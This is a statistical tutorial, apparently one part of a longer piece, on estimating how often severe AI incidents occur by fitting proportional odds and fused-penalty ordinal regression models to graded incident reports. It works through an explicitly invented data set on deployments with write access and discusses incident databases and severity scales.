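# Estimating the rate of severe AI incidents from reports of minor ones: proportional odds models and fused penalties

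## Why severe AI incidents are hard to count and how minor ones might help

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Most incidents on record are minor, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong refund terms or a delivery robot scraping a parked car. A few are severe, involving deaths or very large losses. Regulators, insurers and developers want to know how often severe incidents happen and which deployments are most likely to produce them. There are so few severe incidents that dividing their number by the amount of use usually gives an estimate too imprecise to act on.

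Ordinal regression may help make up for the shortage of data on severe incidents. It is a family of statistical models for outcomes with ordered grades, such as minor, moderate, severe and catastrophic. Such a model can use thousands of minor incidents to estimate which features of a deployment make harm worse, and then apply that estimate to severe ones. This requires an assumption about how harm escalates, and that assumption may be false.

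### Incidents, severity levels and exposure

People who collect reports of AI incidents disagree about what counts as one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news coverage, includes them, while the EU AI Act's term "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened. The wider definition is more useful here because the method needs plenty of data, and near misses add to it. Multiple reports of the same incident count as one incident.

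A severity level is one of a fixed number of ordered grades of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades the database's incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on each of ten types of harm. Few incidents reach the upper levels. Of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 2026, 1,166 were at level 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 were at level 5 (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). For direct environmental damage, MIT lists only one incident above level 1. The grades are also somewhat provisional, because a language model assigns them from news reports and the researchers had not yet fully validated it when Booth described the tool in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026).

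Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, such as miles driven, hours of agent work or conversations. A rate is a count divided by exposure. The driverless-taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 crashes per million miles that injured anyone and 0.01 that caused a serious injury or a death. That is about 183 crashes with any injury and about 3 with a serious injury or a death.

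Public incident databases have no such denominator. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth. More use, more harm per use or more attention from journalists could each cause such a rise. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, attributed the rise partly to more attention from journalists.

### The error of a small count

If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the count over a given exposure follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A count with an expected value of n therefore has a standard deviation of √n and a relative error of 1/√n. The relative error is 32% for ten incidents, 10% for a hundred, and 1% for ten thousand. If ten catastrophic incidents took two years to accumulate, reducing the error to 10% would take another eighteen years at the same rate, and few of the original AI systems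 would still be in use by then.

With counts this small, "plus or minus 32%" is a little misleading, because a count cannot fall below zero and the range of plausible values therefore stretches further upward than downward. Statisticians who work on rare causes of death have a formula that accounts for this. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers that is available in any spreadsheet. For a count of D, the lower 95% limit is the 2.5th percentile of the gamma with shape D, and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile with shape D + 1. Ten events give limits of 4.8 and 18.4, nearly a fourfold range. Until the 2022 data, the US National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths.

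Waymo's three or so serious crashes give limits of 0.6 and 8.8, so the highest plausible rate is fourteen times the lowest. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

For AI incidents, even 1/√n probably understates the relative error. One faulty update to a widely used model can cause many incidents in the same week, and counts of clustered incidents vary more than Poisson counts.

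Often the count is zero, and then 1/√n cannot be used. If each of N trials has probability p of producing an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^N. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this value as 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a million agent tasks without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of three per million. On that evidence, an operator who runs ten million tasks a month could not rule out thirty catastrophes a month.

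The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thorough the detection was before interpreting a count of zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance prescribes the 3/N rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and advises against calculating frequencies from spontaneous reports. AI incident databases consist mostly of spontaneous reports.

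### An invented data set

The following data set is invented. It contains 10,000 reports, each about a different incident, rated on four severity levels: minor (1), moderate (2), severe (3) and catastrophic (4). The deployments differ in one risk factor, a recorded feature that may change how likely or how severe incidents are. Here the risk factor is write access to live systems, meaning that the AI system was allowed to change working software and data as well as read them.

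| Deployment | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without write access | 6,800 | 1,100 | 96 | 4 | 8,000 |
| With write access | 1,200 | 700 | 94 | 6 | 2,000 |
| All | 8,000 | 1,800 | 190 | 10 | 10,000 |

Deployments with write access produced a fifth of the reports and six of the ten catastrophic (level 4) incidents. Level 4 incidents make up 0.3% of their reports, against 0.05% for other deployments, a ratio of six. These are shares of reports, not rates, because the table doesn't include exposure. By the gamma formula, the expected number of catastrophic incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 13.1 for deployments with write access, where six were observed, and from 1.1 to 10.2 for the others, where four were. Write access looks dangerous, but the table alone leaves it very unclear how dangerous.

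### Odds, slopes and logistic regression

Four severity levels have three boundaries between them. An incident passes boundary 1 if it ends at level 2 or higher, and passes boundary 3 only if it ends at level 4. The odds of passing a boundary are the probability of passing it divided by the probability of not passing it. Of the 8,000 incidents without write access, 1,200 passed boundary 1, a probability of 15% and odds of 1,200/6,800, or 0.176. Of the 2,000 incidents with write access, 800 passed it, a probability of 40% and odds of 800/1,200, or 0.667.

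Log-odds are the natural logarithms of these figures: −1.735 and −0.405. Statisticians prefer them because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value. A model can therefore add up the effects of several risk factors on the log-odds scale without ever arriving at an impossible probability. Logistic regression is the standard model of this kind for an outcome with two possibilities:

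log-odds of passing the boundary = a + b × x

Here x is 1 for a deployment with write access and 0 for one without. The intercept a is the log-odds when x is 0, which is −1.735. The slope b is how much the risk factor shifts the log-odds, −0.405 − (−1.735) = 1.33. Raising e to the power of the slope gives e^1.33 = 3.8, the factor by which write access multiplies the odds of passing boundary 1. Each additional risk factor adds a slope to the equation, and a computer searches for the intercept and slopes that make the observed data most probable.

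The same sum at boundary 3 uses the odds 6/1,994 and 4/7,996. It gives a slope of 1.79 and a multiplier of 6.0. The standard error of a slope from a two-by-two table like this is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

√(1/6 + 1/1,994 + 1/4 + 1/7,996) = 0.65

The resulting 95% interval for the multiplier at boundary 3 runs from 1.7 to 21. At boundary 1, the standard error is 0.055 and the interval runs from 3.4 to 4.2. Nearly all of the standard error at boundary 3 comes from the terms 1/6 and 1/4, so it would stay at 0.65 even with ten times as many minor reports, if there were no more catastrophic ones.

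A common rule of thumb allows a logistic regression one slope for every ten events in the rarer outcome, so the ten catastrophic incidents are enough to estimate a slope only for write access. An analyst who also wanted slopes for the sector, the degree of human review and the age of the model would need more incidents. Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, prove a more general limit. For any slope that logistic regression estimates, the large-sample mean squared error, multiplied by the number of observations, is at least 1/(cπ), where π is the highest probability of the rare outcome for any combination of risk factors and c is a constant that depends only on how the risk factors are distributed. As π shrinks towards zero, this lower bound grows without limit.

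### Borrowing from the minor incidents

Their approach relies on the observation that many rare events come at the end of a sequence whose earlier steps are common. A person sees an advertisement, may click on it, and very occasionally buys the product. If the features that predict clicking also predict buying, the clicks provide information about purchases. For AI incidents, the corresponding hypothesis is that whatever turns minor harm into moderate harm also turns severe harm into catastrophic harm. Write access might be one such factor, because it allows both a wrong answer to corrupt a record and an outage to cause permanent data loss.

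If the hypothesis is true, the slope of 1.33 from boundary 1 also holds at boundary 3. We can then estimate the effect of write access from the thousands of lesser incidents, and we need the ten catastrophic ones only to estimate the intercept, which determines how common level 4 is overall. The table is consistent with the hypothesis, since the odds ratio of 3.8 implied by that slope lies inside the interval from 1.7 to 21. This is weak evidence, though, because the interval is wide enough to include 2 and 15 as well.

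Statisticians call equal slopes at every boundary the proportional odds assumption, and it can fail in obvious ways. Faletto and Bien give the example of car buyers who take a test drive purely out of curiosity, so a feature that predicts test drives need not predict sales. Their compromise uses a penalty, a term the analyst adds to the fitting criterion to discourage values that seem implausible in advance. The penalty largely determines the answer where data are scarce, but plentiful data outweigh it. Their estimator, PRESTO, fits a separate slope at each boundary with a fused penalty, which discourages differences between a risk factor's slopes at adjacent boundaries.

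These methods use information about one severity boundary to estimate another. They do not infer severity from frequency, and a study of US airports shows why the distinction matters. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, analysed cases in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway. There were 1,679 such incursions in fiscal year 2024, but only nine were in the two most severe categories. Across 17 years, the estimated overall rate was 29.4 per million take-offs, landings and other operations, with a narrow 95% interval of 29.1 to 29.8. Yet the airports with the most incursions per operation were not those where an incursion was most likely to be severe (the rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.08). If AI deployments are at all similar, many minor reports from one kind of deployment are poor evidence that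 its incidents tend to be severe. The comparison between incidents that stopped at level 1 and those that went further might still carry over to higher severity boundaries.

### Published work on AI incident severity

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit an ordinal regression with a fused penalty to AI incidents. Giudici and colleagues respect the order of the severity levels, but they use Gini indices, which measure how concentrated incidents are across the levels, and do not estimate slopes for risk factors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights each autonomous-vehicle incident from 2014 to 2025 by severity and fits a straight line to the totals over time. The weighted totals rose, though only with marginal significance (p = 0.078), and the result depends on weights the analysts chose in advance.

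Research on vehicle crashes comes closer because it estimates the effects of risk factors on severity. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) covers 1,001 crashes of cars with driver assistance and 548 of cars with automated driving. Fu, Ye and colleagues, in *New insights into factors affecting the severity of autonomous vehicle crashes*, use US records from 2015 to 2022. Both studies fit multinomial logit models, which treat the severity levels as unordered categories. These models do not tie the slopes for one level to those for the next, so their estimates for the most severe crashes still depend on how many such crashes there were.

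## Preparing the incident data: severity scale, unit of counting and risk factors

Before fitting any model, an analyst building a real version of the invented table would have to decide when two reports describe the same incident, which kind of harm to grade and how, which features of a deployment to record, and where to put near misses. The catastrophic level has only ten incidents, so a choice that moves a few rows can greatly change the result there.

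### What counts as one incident

One incident can generate many reports. The 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* came with 565 media reports, or seven to eight each. If an analyst entered each report as a separate row, the ten catastrophic incidents would become about 75 rows, all counted as independent evidence in the regression. The standard error of the slope at boundary 3 would fall from 0.65 to 0.24, and the 95% interval for the multiplier would shrink from 1.7–21 to 3.8–9.5, even though no incidents had been added. Severe incidents probably also attract more reports than minor ones, in which case counting reports would also inflate the share of data at the top level.

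The AI Incident Database therefore distinguishes reports from incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) assigns a later lawsuit, recall or regulator's finding to the record of the original incident. In the guide's example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later issues a notice about the obstruction, the notice is another report on the same incident.

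Two of the guide's provisions affect incident counts. If the same system causes similar harm in a similar way on another occasion, editors may either attach the new event to the old record as a "variant" or open a new record. Editors may also keep one record for a whole campaign, such as a coordinated fraud, and another for a single event within it. An analyst should give each variant its own row, and should drop either the campaign record or the single-event record to avoid counting the same harm twice.

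Combining databases introduces more duplicates. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public collections, counting each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any later lawsuits. The merged data contain 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, which automatically groups news articles into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor classifies each event as an incident or a hazard, meaning a potential harm, based on the majority of its articles.

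One row can still stand for one victim or for thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Six entries described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

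The unit of counting also affects how severe an incident is rated. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale and the whole pattern 4 or 5. The same events could therefore enter a data set as millions of moderate incidents or as one very severe incident. Either unit is acceptable, but an analyst has to use the same one throughout and match the exposure to it when computing a rate. The invented data set has one row for each event or continuing episode, graded at the worst level it reached, and excludes composite accounts.

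### The MIT severity scale

The five-level scale of MIT's tracker is the natural starting point for grading AI incidents. A language model assigns the ratings in two steps, which Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. It first summarises the incident and lists the harms. In a separate call, it rates the severity of each harm from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications.

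The original scale covers ten types of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, malicious content, differential treatment, and harm to civil rights, to democratic norms and to privacy. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. For each type, the model gives a direct rating for harm that the incident itself caused, an indirect rating for secondary harm, and an inferred rating for further harm that the description implies. The original scale therefore produces 30 ratings per incident, or 44,940 for the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 export that Giudici and colleagues analysed.

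The choice among the three kinds of rating affects how harms rank. On Giudici and colleagues' index of how far ratings lean towards the upper levels, malicious content ranks first when the ratings are direct, and financial harm ranks first when they are inferred. Direct ratings are the safest choice for estimating how often harm actually happens, since they involve the least guesswork.

MIT gives an incident the lowest severity level, negligible, for a type of harm even when nobody reported any harm of that type. The 1,166 incidents with a direct financial rating of 1 therefore probably include many that had nothing to do with money. At most 332 incidents in the export did more than negligible direct financial damage. If all 1,498 go into a model of financial severity, the slope at boundary 1 mostly describes which deployments have incidents involving money at all, rather than how financial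 harm escalates, which may have different causes. An analyst could avoid this problem by keeping only incidents in which someone lost money or nearly did. The invented data set follows that rule, and its four levels grade direct financial loss.

Malicious actors account for 567 of the 1,498 incidents, more than any other category, and failures and limitations of the AI systems account for 314. The cost of a fraud depends heavily on whom the fraudster targets, so a study of faulty deployments would do better to exclude incidents caused by malicious actors. Excluding them would reduce the data by more than a third.

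A severity scale can also be properly ordered and still measure the wrong thing. Of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, even though they include the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* acknowledges that the ratings come from a field that grades national-security impact. One of the three substantial incidents consisted of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A regression on these ratings could not estimate the boundary between substantial and severe, because with no incidents above it the best-fitting intercept diverges to minus infinity.

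### Why different harms need separate scales

Combining the harm types would give more data, but it could violate ordinal regression's assumption that every incident at a higher level is worse than every incident at a lower one. MIT offers a view of its tracker that combines them by taking each incident's highest rating in any category. But Mylius does not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. The scale doesn't establish whether a level 3 privacy breach is better or worse than a level 3 injury, or even than a level 2 injury.

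Merging two kinds of harm into one scale can also make the slope differ between boundaries, even when it is constant for each kind. Suppose write access multiplies the odds of passing every boundary by 4 for financial harm and has no effect on offensive content. Suppose also that, among deployments without write access, offensive content makes up nine in ten of the incidents that pass boundary 1 and none of those that pass boundary 3. If passing a boundary is rare, so that odds and probabilities are nearly equal, the multiplier on the merged scale is about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 at boundary 1 and 4 at boundary 3. The proportional odds assumption therefore fails badly on the merged scale, although it holds for each harm separately. An analyst who used the slope at boundary 1 to estimate the effect on catastrophes would conclude that write access hardly matters for them.

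Taking the highest rating can also understate harm. When Gomez and colleagues scored the Grok case against quantified descriptors for each type of harm, it reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators clearly treated it as severe. The scale has no procedure for adding up harm across categories. An analyst could invent one, but would then have to justify how it weighs, say, distress against financial loss. Fitting one model per type of harm is simpler, although some types, such as environmental damage, have too few incidents above level 1 to support any model.

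### Merging and splitting levels

Within one type of harm, an analyst may still wonder whether four or five levels are too many. Suppose we merge levels 3 and 4 of the invented data into a single level, "severe or worse". The top level then holds 200 incidents, 100 from deployments with write access and 100 from the others. The multiplier for write access is

(100/1,900) / (100/7,900) = 4.2

with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 5.5. This is a great improvement on 1.7 to 21, but it is just the estimate for boundary 2, which was available all along. Merging two levels deletes the boundary between them and leaves the odds at the remaining boundaries unchanged. If the proportional odds assumption holds for four levels, it also holds for the three that remain. The drawback is that the model no longer distinguishes catastrophic incidents from severe ones, and the catastrophic ones may be the reason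 for the study.

Splitting a level adds a boundary and another intercept to estimate. This is easy at the bottom of the scale, where thousands of incidents lie on either side of the new boundary, but toward the top the estimates quickly become too imprecise to use. If an analyst split off the three worst of the ten catastrophic incidents, and two of those three involved write access, the standard error of the slope at the new boundary would be about √(1/2 + 1/1) = 1.22. The 95% interval would then run from an eleventh of the estimated multiplier to eleven times it.

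The position of the top boundary also matters. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Raters who know the facts will seldom disagree about whether an incident passed such high, countable thresholds, but very few incidents will pass them. Gomez and colleagues point out that a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. A lower boundary would include more incidents, but raters would probably disagree about them more often.

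### Choosing risk factors

A useful risk factor describes the deployment before the incident, and the analyst must know its value for nearly every row. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an early classification of about a hundred incidents, records the sector, whether the intended users were experts, whether the system was software only, and how independently it acted. High autonomy means no human was involved in carrying out the action, and low autonomy means the system only advised. For engineering data, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, list the type of algorithm, the operating company and the mileage among the variables that earlier studies used.

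Write access is harder to find. Atherton and McGregor describe four main entity fields, which cover the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but none of them records permissions. Someone would have to read the reports to code write access, and many reports would not mention it. News stories about severe incidents are probably more thorough, so missing values would be most common among minor incidents. Dropping incomplete rows would then make incidents overall look more severe than they were.

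Some recorded fields are part of the outcome, such as whether anyone died and how many people the incident affected. These fields will predict severity extremely well because raters use them to judge it, but an operator can't use them to decide beforehand which deployment to worry about.

A risk factor with many categories also adds many slopes to estimate. The standard method gives every category except one its own 0-or-1 variable, so three grades of autonomy need two slopes and ten sectors need nine. If slopes may differ between the three boundaries, the ten sectors need 27. Grouping sectors in advance, on grounds other than their severity record, reduces this number.

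### Near misses and potential severity

Near misses could form the lowest level of the scale, below minor harm. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (Tewari and Paiva, 2022) does this for injuries at industrial sites. Its scale of actual severity starts at 0 for no injury and rises to 4 for one death and 5 for more than one. Tewari and Paiva treat a near miss as an incident like any other that happened to end at level 0.

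Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Deployments with more human review may therefore record more near misses because people make the interventions that count. With near misses at the bottom of the scale, human review would appear to keep incidents from passing boundary 1, and part of that apparent benefit would come from the definition. Some data sets also lack near misses from one of their sources. Allmendinger and colleagues, for instance, screened the OECD's records for harm that had occurred, so near misses from that source would be absent from their merged set.

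Level 1 of the invented data set includes both near misses and small losses, because separating them would require a boundary that depends on who intervened. The definition of a near miss still affects the number of incidents in level 1.

Tewari and Paiva also grade every incident by its potential severity, the worst injury that could have followed, which is never lower than the actual severity. A dropped tool that lands on empty ground may have an actual severity of 0 and a potential severity of 4. They argue that the potential grade matters a great deal for estimating future harm, since serious injuries are scarce and many near misses could have caused one. AI incidents can also have a higher potential severity than actual severity. Gomez and colleagues examined an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where the harm was level 2 or 3 but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had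 exploited the database.

An analyst can use either grade but can't mix them on one scale. The AI Incident Database's early classification mixed them. Its "severe" level covered incidents in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so counts on that scale can't give a rate of deaths or of narrow escapes.

Potential severity is also of limited help in estimating rates. Suppose reviewers decide that 60 of the lesser incidents in the invented data could have reached level 4. Classified by potential severity, the top level then holds 70 incidents instead of 10, and the relative error of the count drops from 32% to 12%. But to estimate the rate of actual catastrophes, we have to multiply by the share of those incidents that did become catastrophic, 10/70, and our estimate of that share still depends on only ten catastrophes.

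The additional cases could make the slope estimates more precise, provided that the factors that make a catastrophe possible also make it happen. Even then, the analysis could be circular. An inspector can judge what a falling tool would have done from its weight and the height of the drop. For an AI agent that corrupts a file, a reviewer will probably ask what else the agent had permission to change. The potential grade would then partly reflect write access, so write access would predict it in a regression.

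### Rating errors at the top level

Suppose the automated rater wrongly grades 0.5% of the 8,000 minor incidents as catastrophic. This adds 40 false cases to the 10 true ones, so the top level appears five times as common as it is. The errors also distort the slope. If they are equally likely in both kinds of deployment, 34 of the false cases come from the 6,800 minor incidents without write access and 6 from the 1,200 with it.

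| | Catastrophic, without write access | Catastrophic, with write access | Multiplier for write access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings | 4 | 6 | 6.0 | 1.7 to 21 |
| With 40 false cases | 38 | 12 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.4 |

The contaminated estimate has a narrower interval than the correct one, and that interval excludes the correct multiplier. The multiplier at boundary 1 barely changes, falling from 3.8 to 3.7. Errors in the opposite direction change the count less, because there are 800 minor incidents for every catastrophic one. If the rater missed a fifth of the true catastrophes, the top level would lose two incidents.

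Errors smaller than a jump from level 1 to level 4 can also inflate the count of catastrophes. If the rater placed one in ten of the 190 severe incidents one level too high, that would add 19 false catastrophes, nearly twice the true number. Such errors are plausible. In spot checks of the MIT ratings in 2025, Mylius found that about 20% of ratings differed by one or two points from a human's, and a few differed by much more.

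MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents on all ten types of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. They then agreed on a consensus rating for each pair. MIT measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more heavily. The kappa between the two reviewers was only 0.31. MIT also compared eight language models with the consensus, and several had a kappa at least as high. MIT concluded that automated rating is viable, and plans a larger study.

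This is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate enough to count catastrophes. The human baseline of 0.31 is low, so matching it shows little, and ten incidents are too few to reveal an error that affects one minor incident in 200. Even if none of the 100 ratings had been falsely catastrophic, the 3/N rule would allow an error rate of up to 3%, or 240 false cases among 8,000. Repeating the ratings reduces only random errors, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The most consistent model gave the same answer in 94% of repeated runs and the least consistent in 69%. Some uncertainty would remain with any rater, human or automated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that doubt about cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable in this kind of record.

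The worst errors are also the easiest to find, because only 50 incidents in the example are rated catastrophic. Two people could read all 50 files in a few days, using a written criterion such as the size of the loss. Countable criteria are preferable because Mylius found more disagreement in the qualitative categories. The reviewers should also read the 190 severe incidents, where most underrated catastrophes are likely to be, and a random sample of the rest. They need not read all 8,000 minor reports, because a few dozen errors among them barely affect the lower boundaries.

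## Fitting the proportional odds model

With one graded row per incident, an analyst could run a separate logistic regression at each severity boundary. The regression at boundary 3 would then treat minor, moderate and severe incidents alike, since none of them is catastrophic, and would ignore most of the information in the grades. The proportional odds model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh published in 1980, fits all the boundaries together:

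log-odds of passing boundary k = log [P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = a_k + b·x

Y is the severity level of an incident, x is the list of its risk factors and b is the list of their slopes. The product b·x is the sum of the risk factors, each multiplied by its slope. Each boundary has its own intercept a_k, but the slopes are the same at every boundary.

The intercepts must fall as k rises, because an incident that passes boundary 3 has also passed boundaries 1 and 2. With four levels and ten predictors, the model has 13 parameters to estimate, compared with 33 for three separate regressions.

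The formula gives the probability of passing each boundary, and the probability of ending at a particular level follows by subtraction:

P(Y = k) = P(Y > k − 1) − P(Y > k)

For level 1 the first term is 1, and for the top level the second term is 0.

Sign conventions vary across papers, textbooks and software. Faletto and Bien write the same model for the odds of Y ≤ k, so a positive slope in their formula means a milder outcome. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, also starts from Y ≤ k but subtracts b·x, as does polr, a widely used function in the statistical language R. Their slopes therefore match the ones here, but their intercepts have the opposite sign.

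### The hidden severity score

The single slope follows from a simple model of how incidents are graded. Suppose each incident has an unobserved, continuous severity score equal to b·x + u. The random term u covers everything the risk factors leave out, such as luck or how quickly someone noticed the problem. Thresholds t_1 < t_2 < t_3 divide the range of scores into four levels, and an incident passes boundary k if its score exceeds t_k.

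Ding assumes that u follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, for which the probability of a value above z is 1/(1 + e^z). Then

P(Y > k) = P(u > t_k − b·x) = 1 / (1 + e^(t_k − b·x))

Dividing this by P(Y ≤ k), which is one minus the same expression, gives odds of e^(b·x − t_k). The log-odds are b·x − t_k, which is McCullagh's formula with a_k = −t_k.

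In this picture, a risk factor shifts the whole distribution of scores by b without changing its shape. The shift is the same wherever the thresholds lie, so the slope is the same at every boundary. The levels in the running example grade financial loss, so the score could be something like the logarithm of the money lost. A constant shift would then mean that write access multiplies losses of all sizes by the same factor. If write access instead made losses more variable, with more trivial and more ruinous ones, the slope would be larger at the high boundaries than at the low ones.

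### Fitting the running example

The earlier calculations, one boundary at a time, gave these multipliers for write access:

| Boundary | Odds without write access | Odds with write access | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (moderate or worse) | 1,200/6,800 | 800/1,200 | 3.78 | 3.4 to 4.2 |
| 2 (severe or worse) | 100/7,900 | 100/1,900 | 4.16 | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| 3 (catastrophic) | 4/7,996 | 6/1,994 | 6.02 | 1.7 to 21 |

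To fit a single slope, a computer searches for the values that make the data most probable, as in logistic regression, but it uses all four levels at once. Ding notes that the logarithm of this probability is a concave function, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

The fitted slope is 1.334, and the intercepts are −1.735, −4.32 and −7.35. The common multiplier is e^1.334 = 3.8, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 4.2. For deployments with write access, adding the slope to the intercepts gives log-odds of −0.40, −2.99 and −6.02 for passing the three boundaries, or probabilities of 40.1%, 4.8% and 0.24%. By subtraction, 59.9% of their incidents should end at level 1, 35.3% at level 2, 4.5% at level 3 and 0.24% at level 4. The same calculation for both groups gives the fitted counts below.

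| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without write access, observed | 6,800 | 1,100 | 96 | 4 |
| Without write access, fitted | 6,801 | 1,095 | 99 | 5.1 |
| With write access, observed | 1,200 | 700 | 94 | 6 |
| With write access, fitted | 1,198 | 706 | 91 | 4.9 |

The common slope is very nearly a weighted average of the three separate slopes. The weights depend on how precise each slope is and how much the incidents behind them overlap, since a catastrophic incident counts as passing all three boundaries. Boundary 1 has a weight of about 95%, boundary 2 just under 5%, and boundary 3 about 0.02%. The estimated effect of write access on catastrophes is therefore essentially its effect on whether an incident gets past level 1. The separate multipliers rise with each boundary, but 3.8 lies inside all three intervals. With so few catastrophic incidents, even a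 formal test of the proportional odds assumption could miss a large difference.

The interval from 3.4 to 4.2 also assumes that the incidents are independent. Cao, Megirian and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Ordinal Analysis of Cereal Growth Stage Data from Oat Trials*, analysed growth stages for ten oat plants in each of 90 plots. Plants in the same plot share soil and treatment, so treating the 900 scores as independent would make the standard errors too small. The paper's model therefore gave each plot its own random shift on the hidden scale, which substantially changed the uncertainty of comparisons between treatments that varied from plot to plot. Incidents in the same deployment likewise share the same write access. If the 2,000 incidents with write access came from twenty deployments, the true interval could be much wider than the calculated one, and an analyst should give each deployment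 its own shift.

Researchers already fit this kind of model to incident reports in other fields. In *Large Language Models for Injury Surveillance*, Yang, Momeni Rad and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract contributing factors from reports of e-bike incidents, 710 from a US consumer-product database and 2,376 from emergency-department records. They then fitted proportional odds models, which they call "ordered logit", to the complete records from each source. In the consumer-product database, incidents involving rider behaviour or loss of control tended to be more severe, and those involving equipment faults less so. When they modelled both sources together, the data were consistent with some slopes being equal across sources but clearly rejected equal thresholds. This is unsurprising because the two sources define their severity levels differently, but it suggests that intercepts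 estimated from one AI incident database may not apply to another.

### Severity given an incident, and severity per use

So far every row has been an incident, and the model has described how severe an incident is once it happens. This version needs no exposure data, but it doesn't estimate how often incidents happen. A risk factor could double the number of incidents at every severity level and still have a slope of zero.

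The alternative is an all-use version, in which every unit of exposure is a row. Each agent task or conversation gets a grade, which is 0 for the many uneventful ones. A new boundary 0 separates uneventful use from incidents of any kind, and the slope now describes how a risk factor changes the odds that a single use causes harm beyond a given level. Faletto and Bien's advertising example has this form, because its lowest category is people who saw an advertisement and did not click.

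The two versions use the same formula, but a common slope means something very different in each. Suppose incidents of every level are rare per unit of use. The odds of passing a boundary are then almost equal to the probability, so in the all-use version

P(Y > k) ≈ e^(a_k) × e^(b·x)

Subtracting neighbouring boundaries gives the probability of ending at level k:

P(Y = k) ≈ (e^(a_(k−1)) − e^(a_k)) × e^(b·x)

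At the top level the second term in the bracket is zero. The risk factors appear only in the last factor, e^(b·x), which is the same at every level. If write access doubles the rate of minor incidents, it must also double the rate of catastrophes. Dividing the rate at level 1 by the rate at level 3 cancels e^(b·x) altogether:

rate of level 1 / rate of level 3 ≈ (e^(a_0) − e^(a_1)) / (e^(a_2) − e^(a_3))

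The ratio of minor to severe incidents is therefore the same in every deployment, whatever its risk factors. Workplace-safety specialists call such a fixed ratio the accident triangle.

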